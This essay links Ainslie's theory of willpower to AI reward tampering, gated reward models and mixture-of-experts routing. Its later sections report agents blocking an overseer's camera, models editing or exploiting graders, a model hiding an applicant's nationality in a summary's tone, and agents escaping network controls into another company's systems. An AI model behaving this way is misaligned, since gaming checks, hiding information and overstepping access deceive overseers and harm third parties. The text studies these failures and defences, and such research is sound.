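Scott-Kakures, reviewing Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, quotes a demonstration that Ainslie gives to audiences. More than half of the people in an audience usually prefer a cheque for $100 now to one for $200 in three years. Almost everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six, although this is the same choice with six years added to both delays.

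### Five choices instead of one

Now suppose the choice between 60 and 100 comes up every three days, five times in all. The table gives the value of each reward as it appears today.

| Choice comes up | 60 at once | 100 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| In 3 days | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| In 6 days | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| In 9 days | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| In 12 days | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Total | 94.2 | 98.7 |

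Only today's choice favours the smaller reward. If a person has to make all five choices the same way, the larger, later rewards have the higher total value, 98.7 to 94.2. This depends on the shape of the discount curve. Ainslie (2003) points out in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* that with exponential discounting every row would have the same ratio, so adding the rows would change nothing.

But the person could take the 60 today and wait for the 100 on the other four occasions, which is worth 60 + 48.7 = 108.7. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, acknowledges that a plan of this kind always beats consistent patience. So besides seeing the choices as a series, she needs a reason to think that an exception today would put the later rewards at risk.

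Ainslie argues that people predict their own behaviour from what they see themselves do. Someone who gives in today will expect to give in next time, and so has much less reason to resist. Today's choice therefore becomes a test case for the whole series of similar choices. A *personal rule* specifies which choices are test cases, and so what counts as a lapse.

Giving in today gains her 10. The four later choices are worth 48.7 if she keeps the rule and 34.2 if she abandons it, a difference of 14.5. Patience today is therefore worthwhile only if it raises her chance of keeping the rule later by more than 10/14.5, or about 69 percentage points. If the series has ten choices instead of five, the required increase falls to about 44 points.

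A thought experiment by Monterosso and Ainslie makes the same point without numbers. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette in front of her. If the angel instead promises that she will never smoke after today, she again has no reason to refuse it. Abstaining is worth the effort only if her future smoking is in doubt and today's choice affects what she expects of herself.

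The situation classifier here is her judgement of whether today is an ordinary case or an exception, and the rule applies only to ordinary cases. But she makes that judgement when the smaller reward is most attractive. If she can call today an exception and still trust the rule, she gains 10.

### Loopholes and bright lines

*Picoeconomics* (Ainslie, 1992) describes a dieter facing Thanksgiving dinner. She could suspend the diet on major holidays, in company, when food would otherwise go to waste, or "just this once". A person can nearly always find some principle that excuses the case at hand, so anyone who accepts every such principle soon has no rule left.

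Some exceptions are safe, but Ainslie requires the occasion to be rare and distinct from occasions that come up too often. Thanksgiving may qualify if the dieter can tell it apart from Sundays and a cousin's birthday. Her decision depends on whether she guesses that this exception will make her less confident of keeping to the diet. She may accept a small loss of confidence if enough remains to deter most lapses.

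That guess is easy to corrupt. In his 1999 account, Ainslie describes how a short-term interest can lead a dieter to make slightly larger exceptions each time, until the diet is useless although she has never clearly broken it. A reasonable baseline for judging takeover is the list of exceptions she would have approved a week earlier, with no food in front of her. Thanksgiving would probably be on it. An exception that occurs to her only when dessert arrives deserves more suspicion, though it might still be a good one, since nobody foresees every case.

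One defence is a *bright line*, a boundary that nobody can move just a little. The line between some alcohol and none is bright, unlike the line between two drinks and three. Ainslie uses this idea to explain why Alcoholics Anonymous advises members to regard themselves as helpless against alcohol. They still use willpower, but they stop trying to choose among principles for drinking. Overeaters and overspenders have a harder problem. They can't stop eating or spending altogether, so they have to make one diet or budget stand out from the others they might retreat to.

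A bright-line rule improves the classifier by leaving it fewer distinctions to make, but it also rules out harmless exceptions.

### What rigid rules cost

Ainslie thinks that willpower has serious side effects. The precedent a choice sets can come to matter more than the choice itself, so a person reasons about a slice of cake like a lawyer. She may also refuse things that are compatible with her long-term interest, for fear that she will later see them as lapses. Rules give people a motive to distort their perception of reality, and a rule that a person can enforce isn't necessarily the one that serves her best in the long run.

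The drawback of personal rules most relevant to gates appears after a lapse. A lapse suggests that the person's will is weak, and this belief can weaken it further. She has a strong incentive to blame some feature of the situation, because this protects her confidence elsewhere. She decides that she can't resist smoking after meals, or can't keep her temper with incompetent clerks. Ainslie calls such an area a *lapse district*, after the vice districts that Victorian cities tolerated. She then stops attempting self-control there, and the behaviour seems to follow automatically from the situation.

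Here the impulse gains control through a change in categories and needn't become any stronger. The arrangement is stable because the rule survives. Ainslie observes that short-term interests do best when they live off long-term ones without destroying them. For example, a spendthrift might overspend only on holiday, because the holiday's clear limits protect the budget for the rest of the year.

### Bénabou and Tirole's model

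In Bénabou and Tirole's economic model in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), people infer the strength of their will from their conduct because they can't remember it reliably. A person learns how strong her will is only during a craving. Afterwards she can't recall the feeling accurately, but she may remember what she did, so her actions give her a reputation with herself.

The model has two periods, and each runs as follows:

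1. The person either indulges at once, for a payoff a, or tries to resist. At that moment the payoff feels like a/γ, where γ is at most 1.
2. If she tries, a craving follows. Holding out costs c and brings a later benefit B. Giving up avoids the cost but brings only a smaller benefit b.
3. During the craving, the cost feels like c/β, where β is her strength of will. It is either high (β_H) or low (β_L), and she begins with a probability ρ that it is high.

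With no future to consider, she holds out if c/β is less than B − b. Bénabou and Tirole assume that this is true for a strong-willed person and false for a weak-willed one. The second period gives the weak-willed person a further reason to hold out in the first. She does so if

c/β_L − (B − b) ≤ δλL,

where L is what she would lose in the second period by remembering a lapse, λ is the chance that she remembers it, and δ is the ordinary discount between periods.

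As an invented example, let B = 10, b = 4.5, c = 3, a = 3, γ = 0.6 and δ = 1, with β equal to 0.6 or 0.5. In the second period, trying to resist is worth 10 − 3 = 7 if she is strong-willed and 4.5 if she is weak-willed, while indulging feels worth 3/0.6 = 5. She tries only if 7ρ + 4.5(1 − ρ) > 5, which requires ρ > 0.2.

Suppose she starts above that level but is weak-willed. In the first period the craving feels like 3/0.5 = 6, and the benefit of holding out is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. The craving exceeds the benefit by 0.5, so on that comparison alone she would give in. But a remembered lapse would convince her that she is weak-willed, and next time she wouldn't try, which would lower her payoff by 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. She therefore holds out if 1.5λ is more than 0.5, that is, if λ, her chance of remembering a lapse, is more than one in three.

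In the model, people who are more confident in their willpower control themselves more, even when their actual willpower is the same. Better memory for lapses also increases self-control. Strict outside control can do harm later, because someone whose parents forced her to behave well has learned nothing about her own willpower. If her confidence in it is too low to begin with, she won't test it once the control ends.

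### When excuses are hard to check

Bénabou and Tirole then let circumstances vary. On hard days, resisting is more difficult, perhaps because the person is ill or a host has prepared a special dessert. After an easy day, she has probability ν of correctly recalling that it was easy. Otherwise she can't rule out that it was hard, so an excuse remains plausible. Strong-willed people always resist on easy days, and weak-willed people always give in on hard ones. This leaves four possible rules, apart from mixtures of them.

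| Rule | Strong-willed, hard day | Weak-willed, easy day |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Gives in | Holds out |
| Bright-line | Holds out | Holds out |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best, since it excuses only real hardship. If ν = 1, and the person can always tell real hardship from an invented excuse, she can sustain the rule when she is confident enough and the costs fall in a suitable range. If ν = 0, the rule breaks down. A weak-willed person can pass off a lapse on an easy day as a response to hardship. A strong-willed person tends to become more compulsive, because even a genuine excuse looks suspicious and she has to prove herself by persisting when it would be sensible to stop.

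The more a weak-willed person trusts herself, the more readily she believes her own excuses. In part of the model, her self-control falls towards zero as her initial confidence rises. This reverses the earlier result, where forgetting lapses was the only problem.

Keeping a diary can help, but only if she has an incentive to keep it honestly. In Bénabou and Tirole's version, inventing a convincing false entry must be more trouble than she expects it to be worth. They also consider a rule never to look for excuses. Such a rule can be self-enforcing if she treats any memory of looking for an excuse as a sign that she didn't have one. She then doesn't need to judge how good the excuse was, the judgement temptation is most likely to distort.

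Ainslie accepts most of Bénabou and Tirole's model but objects to its discounting. In his view, they keep the general form of the exponential curve and so have to attribute impulses to visceral arousal, such as hunger or craving. This explanation would leave out slow forms of impulsiveness, such as procrastination.

### Evidence from choices in series

The most relevant experiment is by Kirby and Guastello (2001), whose design Bénabou and Tirole describe. Kirby and Guastello first used auctions to find a pair of sums for each participant such that the participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. They then offered the immediate choice again and explained that it would return after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and that participants could choose differently each time. This explanation alone led 33% to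 switch to the larger sum.

In another condition, Kirby and Guastello also told participants that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. In that condition, 46% switched, though the difference from 33% was not statistically significant. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84% switched.

The 84% figure supports adding up hyperbolic values, but it is weak evidence about personal rules, because a binding choice allows no exceptions. The 33% figure is better evidence for rules, but it also means that two-thirds of people with a known reversal still took the money immediately. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments on choosing in series, three of which had positive results.

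Later studies have mostly used binding series. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, had 252 people make choices that each produced one, three or nine rewards. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains in Cigarette Smokers*, randomly assigned 302 smokers to choices about gaining or losing money. Grouping the choices increased how much the smokers valued delayed losses more than it did for delayed gains. This is encouraging for helping people quit, since much of the harm of smoking is a delayed loss. However, these smokers were choosing about money and could not make exceptions.

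Direct evidence of self-prediction is scarce. Ainslie discusses an experiment by Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which 200 adults did long, boring tasks a week apart and predicted how much they would do. The participants showed little awareness that their first performance would help predict their second. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions. That is a fair point about the design, but the experiment still doesn't support his theory.

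He finds better support in relapse. People who give in after a period of abstinence often suddenly lose confidence that they can resist the next temptation. Maisto and colleagues found that alcoholics' craving followed the belief that they had drunk alcohol, rather than the alcohol itself. This fits a theory based on what people infer from their own actions, but it doesn't establish that fear of such an inference keeps them sober.

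### Objections to the theory

Several critics doubt the hyperbolic discounting curve. In *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005), a reply to commentators on his earlier work, Ainslie called the evidence for it overwhelming. But in a 2021 article he acknowledged that exponential curves better fit the financial choices of about half of adults. He suggests that these adults discounted hyperbolically as children and learned to compensate. That may be true, but adult choices alone can't test it if consistent choices count as successful compensation and inconsistent ones as the underlying curve.

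Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, thinks that Ainslie gives too much weight to delay. Animals rarely face choices that differ only in timing, and much of what humans must learn is how to deal with uncertainty. A person who takes 60 now over 100 later may simply doubt that the 100 will arrive.

Other commentators question what willpower achieves. Ainslie argues that firm resolve can become effortless, and cites Orthodox Jewish smokers who neither smoke nor feel the urge to on the Sabbath. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, reply that such cases are habits left behind by earlier resolve. *Willpower is overrated*, another commentary on Ainslie's 2021 article, notes that studies of daily life disagree about how often people succeed in resisting temptation. Some find that people fail more than half the time when they try.

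Scott-Kakures argues that hyperbolic discounting explains why someone prefers abstinence in the morning and whiskey at noon, but less easily explains why a drinker reaches for the bottle while still judging that abstaining would be better. He also takes up the philosopher Michael Bratman's objection that having abstained yesterday may be evidence that I will abstain today, but it is hard to see how it gives me a reason to.

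Bratman also denies that a person is in a true prisoner's dilemma with her future selves, the model Ainslie takes from game theory, because she has no motive to punish a past self for defecting. Ainslie answers that she needs no such motive, because a past lapse makes future cooperation less likely and so reduces the incentive to cooperate now. This preserves the prediction but makes the bargaining look less necessary. *The will* (2005), a commentary on Ainslie's earlier work, similarly concludes that present actions help to predict future ones but that the picture of competing parties inside a person is unconvincing. The five-choice example supports this reading, since its 69-point threshold requires only that a person forecast her own behaviour from what she does today.

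## Agents that tamper with what their reward function sees

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* is a program that turns information about the world into a number, and training adjusts a machine's behaviour to make the total of those numbers as high as possible. If the machine can influence the information, it can raise the total without doing its task or changing the reward function. Similarly, a dieter can get around her rule without changing it by deciding that an ordinary Tuesday is a special occasion.

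Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the information that reaches the reward function as

O = O(S; Θ),

where S is the state of the world, O is the observation, and Θ describes how the observation depends on the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in Θ is harmless. For example, a robot's camera shows something different when the robot turns its head. *Reward-input tampering* means pushing Θ outside its intended range. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The car's position is part of S and hasn't changed, but the GPS reading no longer depends on it in the right way.

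The definition refers to features that matter for the task because some tampering leaves the sensor working. If an agent holds a photograph in front of a camera, the camera still works, but its image no longer contains information about the room. Someone also has to decide the intended range, much as a claim of internal takeover needs a baseline.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid containing a diamond and a rock. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and the reward function receives the same view. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area.

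Two other squares alter the view. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

An agent that does not tamper takes one step up and one to the right, which puts the diamond in the goal area, and then stops. An agent can earn more reward by visiting the fake-diamond square until all four squares in its view seem to hold diamonds, and then walking to the goal area. The reward function then counts several diamonds there at every step, although the only real one is still where it started.

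Reward-function tampering is a different problem, in which the agent changes the program that calculates the reward. In another version of the grid, the agent can step on switches that set how much each object is worth. An ordinary agent sets the value of both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both.

An agent can also exploit a badly specified reward function without tampering with the function or its inputs. Suppose the designer gave a point each time a diamond entered the goal area. The agent could collect points by repeatedly pushing one diamond in and out, and every observation would be accurate. A better reward function would fix this, but it wouldn't stop the agent with the fake diamonds, because any function that uses only the current view would receive the same false input.

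### What tampering costs the agent

An agent that corrupts its own observations may lose information it needs. Everitt and colleagues argue that this somewhat discourages tampering when the agent and the reward function share an observation. If the reward function has its own channel, the incentive to tamper is stronger because the agent can corrupt that channel while keeping its own observations intact.

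In an invented example, a warehouse robot works ten-hour shifts, and its reward function counts the parcels on a shelf through a camera. Stacking parcels earns 5 points an hour, or 50 a shift. Taping a photograph of a full shelf over the lens earns 8 points an hour. If the robot also steers by that camera, the photograph blinds it. If it then gets stuck after three hours and earns nothing more, it ends up with 24 points, fewer than it would have earned by stacking. If it steers by a second camera, it can keep going for the whole shift and collect 80. With these numbers, tampering earns more than stacking whenever the robot can keep going for more than 6¼ hours.

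Having the agent and its reward function share an observation is a weak safeguard against tampering. The agent in the diamond grid shares its view with the reward function, but covering that view is still the most rewarding plan, presumably because an agent that knows the grid can reach the goal area without seeing.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents in a grid where the task was to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the task when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each step lost 0.01. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The camera was useful only to the overseer, and the agents didn't need it to find their way. Blocking it therefore lost them points only through extra steps, and the second box's point would have offset up to 100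 of those.

That camera supplied the signal for a very simple gate, which decided when the agent had to stop. Designers might give a gate its own sensor to make it independent of the components it controls. This helps if the components can't affect the sensor. If they can, a separate sensor may be worse than a shared one, because a component can corrupt it without harming its own work. When an expert in a robot's controller relies on the same images as the gate, obscuring those images also harms the expert's work. Having two sensors still helps if someone compares them, because a disagreement can reveal tampering.

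### Rewards that depend on history or belief

One remedy is to give the reward function the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, so that it can detect that the agent stepped on the fake-diamond square regardless of what the latest observation shows. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward the agent only for following that policy. In the diamond grid, it would reward the agent for moving one step up, one step right and then staying put. They concede that this extreme version is useless in practice, because a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. A practical reward function would have to recognise success however the agent achieved it, which is difficult if the agent can influence the evidence.

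Another remedy, taken from Bill Hibbard, calculates the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans ahead has a predictive model, which summarises past observations in a belief and uses it to predict future ones. In the diamond grid, a good model must track where the real diamond is, because the view might become clear again. Taping fake diamonds to the lens therefore doesn't change the agent's belief about where the real one is, so it earns no reward.

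This works only if observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. If no possible observation distinguished real diamonds from fake ones, nothing would lead the model to distinguish them. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could look for beliefs that the reward function misreads.

The agent could then target the predictive model. Suppose the belief (0.9, 0.1) means the agent is 90% sure the diamond is in the goal area. If the model starts storing the two numbers in the opposite order, the reward function will read the same belief as 10%. An agent that is 90% sure the diamond is *outside* the goal area could gain from this change.

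To prevent this, the agent can evaluate every plan with its current predictive model, and plan as if that model would also determine all its later actions. Changing the model then can't improve any plan's score, so the agent has no incentive to change it. If the agent instead considers that a changed model would change its later actions, it may have a reason to protect the current model, possibly even from engineers who want to improve it.

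The result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the model, for example, the agent might have an incentive to change it to impress them. The result also covers only incentives, so an agent with no incentive to corrupt its view might still do so by accident.

### A test with learning agents

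Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a related idea, in which the agent uses its current values to judge what it should learn from. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method works as follows:

1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
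2. It scores the behaviour of both copies using the original agent's current estimates of reward and future value.
3. It adds the experience to the agent's training data only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

This is a gate on learning, and its reliability depends on those estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, an experience that passes can lower the agent's true performance by at most 2ε. For example, suppose ε = 3 and an experience would lower true performance from 50 to 45. The estimates could be 47 without the experience and 48 with it, so it might pass. An experience that lowered performance from 50 to 43 could not pass, because the estimate would be at least 47 without it and at most 46 with it.

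Across four grids and three simulated robot tasks, agents using this method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In one grid, which involves reward-input tampering, the agent has to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when Opryshko and colleagues calculated the scores with a model of the world that the bucket did not fool. Belief-based rewards in effect need such a model too, and here the researchers supplied it.

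The method also needs some initial experience without tampering. In one grid, 300 training steps on a safe version were enough, but without them the method did no better than ordinary learning. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the initial reward estimates worked as well as training on the true reward, so the gate made a clear difference only in the other two.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the agent before and after each small update, but this didn't reliably prevent tampering. The agent's behaviour changes only once its value estimates are higher for the new behaviour, so a check that uses those estimates accepts the change. A gate that learns from the data it admits can therefore start to admit what it should reject.

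### Short-sighted training

Blocking a camera increases the agent's reward only later, so another approach is to train the agent to ignore later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues propose training on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. Pushing a box in front of the camera brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no good reason for it will not rate it as useful. Agents trained this way did not learn to block the camera.

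The method doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, and it may also stop the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. In an experiment on loan decisions, when Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the outcome, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, which was supposed to leave nationality out.

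Short-sightedness can also fail when nobody has changed the reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020) study *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. In the second case the observations are accurate but the world has changed, so protecting the sensors wouldn't help. Krueger et al. call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were not there.

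In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a game in which its reward depends on its present move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | +½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always adds ½ to the present reward but subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that considers only the present reward should therefore defect, which is the intended behaviour in this test. Ordinary short-sighted learners defected almost every time.

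Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½, so replacement favours cooperators. Replacement thus selected for longer-term reward, even though each learner's own training was still short-sighted.

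The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, repeatedly moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that the consequences of a learner's actions fall on the next learner in that copy. If a cooperator and a defector swap places after every step, the cooperator always arrives just after a defection and earns −1, while the defector always arrives just after cooperation and earns +½. Replacement then favours the defector. In the experiments, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners in most cases, but with only ten learners and replacement at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

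Context swapping failed in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster and shifted their interests further. Context swapping made no noticeable difference to either change, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning.

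Krueger and colleagues think that context swapping doesn't suit this environment. The copies begin with the same users but diverge, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for another, whereas moves in the simple game have the same consequences in every copy. A real service has no identical user populations to rotate its algorithms through. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't measure how much real recommenders do this, but it does show that changing the training method can increase the effect even if the measure of success stays the same.

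### Reward models with a gate

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that has learned from human ratings to score answers. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each answer on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A gate sets the weight of each objective according to the request. It should give safety a large weight when a request could easily lead to an unsafe answer, and give more weight to helpfulness for a maths question.

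Writing x for the prompt and y for the answer, the final score is

R = w₁(x)·r₁(x, y) + … + w₁₉(x)·r₁₉(x, y),

where each r is an adjusted score on one objective and each w is its weight. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1.

The objective scores depend on both the prompt and the answer, but the gate depends only on the prompt. Its input is the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt, which the answer cannot affect because the network processes text from left to right. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, also describes ArmoRM's gate as depending on the prompt.

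This matters because the language model being trained writes the answer but usually not the prompt. In an invented case with two objectives and a dangerous request, the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness a weight of 0.2.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 |

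The careful answer scores 0.78 and the harmful one 0.26. Suppose the gate also read the answer, and the harmful answer looked enough like a maths solution for the gate to change its weights to 0.1 and 0.9. The harmful answer would then score 0.82 and win, although its safety score was still 0.1. Training would teach the language model to disguise harmful answers as maths solutions. In ArmoRM, an answer can't change its own weights this way because the gate never reads it.

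This protection prevents the gate from increasing the weight on safety when a harmless-looking question receives an answer that volunteers something dangerous. The protection is also incomplete in longer conversations, because Wang and colleagues count earlier turns as part of the prompt. The language model wrote some of those turns, so its earlier answers can affect how the reward model weighs its later ones. A model could learn to exploit this if its training rewarded whole conversations.

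The scores a gate combines can be biased even when the gate itself is protected. Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives gave higher scores to longer answers. No choice of non-negative weights was likely to remove such a widespread bias, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective's score.

### Language models and their graders

Farquhar and colleagues also gave a language model influence over its own grading. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Short-sighted training gave a lower measured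 reward and better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer, which may have affected the strategies it tried.

Models have tampered in ordinary evaluations without being encouraged to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in its grading in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function may have given o3 the idea of bypassing it and made that easier to do, though the second set was also harder and used different supporting software.

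The simplest defence is to keep the grader where the agent can't alter it. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents built on two small open models to improve machine-learning programs. The agents tried to change the evaluation code in about half of the runs. None of these attempts affected the score when it was calculated with an untouched copy of the code kept elsewhere. But in tests with scripted attacks, the attacker could still train on the test data unless a second defence blocked access to it.

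Stronger models have given similar results. *OWE-Bench* (2026) checked 2,912 long engineering trials by 14 models and found attempts to exploit the grading in 38 of them. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

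Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They therefore prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper. The evidence so far is mixed. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the expected answers and the final decision outside everything the agent's code can control. Agents then attacked it with full knowledge of the grading code. The system rejected 75% of the attempts. The isolation held, but most of the other attempts succeeded because the original tests were too weak to catch wrong answers.

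However, Houlamy and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 that supports the more pessimistic view. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for material related to their tasks. The agents got out through weaknesses in a service they had permission to use, so a list of approved destinations would not have stopped them.

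## What the router of a mixture-of-experts model decides

The gate in ArmoRM takes only the prompt as input, so an answer can't change how the reward model weighs it. Many language models contain gates without this protection. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which of many sub-networks, called experts, process each token (a word or part of a word). The router bases its choice on the model's internal state, which the experts in earlier layers have already changed.

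### From scores to experts

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state* h, which the layers update in turn. A mixture-of-experts layer works as follows:

1. The router stores a list of weights wᵢ for each expert i. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight and adds up the results. This dot product, zᵢ = wᵢ·h, is the expert's score.
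2. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over all the experts in the layer.
3. The router keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities. The others do nothing for this token.
4. The router divides each of those k probabilities by their total, which gives each chosen expert a share gᵢ. Some models skip this step.
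5. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its share and adds the results to the hidden state.

The hidden state is therefore the router's gating signal. The router's weights stay fixed after training unless someone fine-tunes the model or tampers with it.

In each layer, Mixtral uses 2 of 8 experts, gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025, *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*). Some models also have *shared experts*, which process every token, so a change in routing can't switch them off.

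Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0.5, and k = 2. The table shows what happens if the third score rises by 0.15.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Share | New score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 2.0 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 30.7% | 47.5% | 1.9 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 27.8% | 0% | 1.95 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.6% | 0% | 0.5 | 0% |

The second expert's share falls from about 47% to zero, although its score hasn't changed. If the third expert's score had risen by only 0.05, the shares would have stayed the same, because the third expert still wouldn't have been chosen and the shares depend only on the scores of the chosen experts. A small change in the hidden state can therefore have no effect or replace an expert completely.

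Scores this close are realistic. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) reports that in gpt-oss-20b the highest of the four chosen experts has on average only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, which corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.1. Together the four hold 15% of the total probability, only slightly more than the 12.5% that any four would hold if all 32 experts were equal. Replacing one of the four may not matter much if its replacement would process the token similarly.

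### How one expert can influence later routing

An expert can't affect the choice that activated it, because the router chooses before the expert runs. But the next layer's router reads a hidden state that includes the expert's output. If the output is o and the expert's share is g, the score of expert j in the next layer becomes

wⱼ·(h + g·o) = wⱼ·h + g(wⱼ·o).

The expert shifts each later score by the dot product of its output with the router's weights, multiplied by its share.

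Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers. Expert X has a share of 0.5 and an output of (1, −1). In the next layer, the router's weights are (0.5, −0.1) for expert Y and (−0.1, 0.1) for expert Z. Their dot products with X's output are 0.6 and −0.2. Multiplied by X's share, these raise Y's score by 0.3 and lower Z's by 0.1. If Y's score would have been 1.0 and Z's 1.2 without X, they are now 1.3 and 1.1, so Y ranks above Z.

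The equation is exact only if nothing happens between the two layers. In practice, the model rescales the hidden state and runs an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) approximates these intermediate steps with a linear map and adds up the shifts that earlier experts cause in each later router's scores. It then compares the results when later routers can choose again with the results when they must keep their original experts. The difference is the part of an expert's influence that works through routing.

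Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RARE* that a change to the hidden state doesn't affect any of the router's scores if the change has a zero dot product with every expert's router weights. The same change may still affect later routers, because the layers in between transform it.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) splits the hidden state in six models into the part that the current router can read and the part it can't. The unreadable part predicted the next layer's top expert about 65–75% of the time, against about 35% for the readable part. The paper proposes that experts transform the content of the hidden state into the next router's signal. This is plausible, but the unreadable part may predict better simply because it contains more information, since a router with 128 experts can read at most 128 independent directions in a hidden state that usually has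 thousands. Attention also writes to the unreadable part, so the figures don't show how much of the signal comes from experts.

This establishes a pathway from experts to later routers, but it isn't evidence that any expert pursues control. An expert that shifts later routers' scores may be doing useful work, such as marking a token as part of a computer program so that later layers treat it as code.

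The order of the layers also limits how an expert can influence its own selection. Its output reaches only later layers, both for the current token and, through attention, for later tokens. Each new token starts again at the first layer, so the expert can affect its own router only through the text that the model writes. Suppose an expert helps produce the apologetic opening words of a refusal, and its router tends to choose it for apologetic text. The expert might then stay active for the rest of the refusal, much as component B did in the earlier example, without having any aim.

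Consistent with this, Fayyaz and colleagues report that experts associated with refusals were active mainly on the tokens of refusals, and experts associated with harmful answers mainly on harmful tokens. But the same pattern would appear if the router responded to the text and these experts contributed little to generating it.

### Refusals that depend on a few experts

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests. If the router determines whether a model refuses, anything that influences routing could switch refusals off. Two studies support this, finding that refusals depend heavily on a small number of experts.

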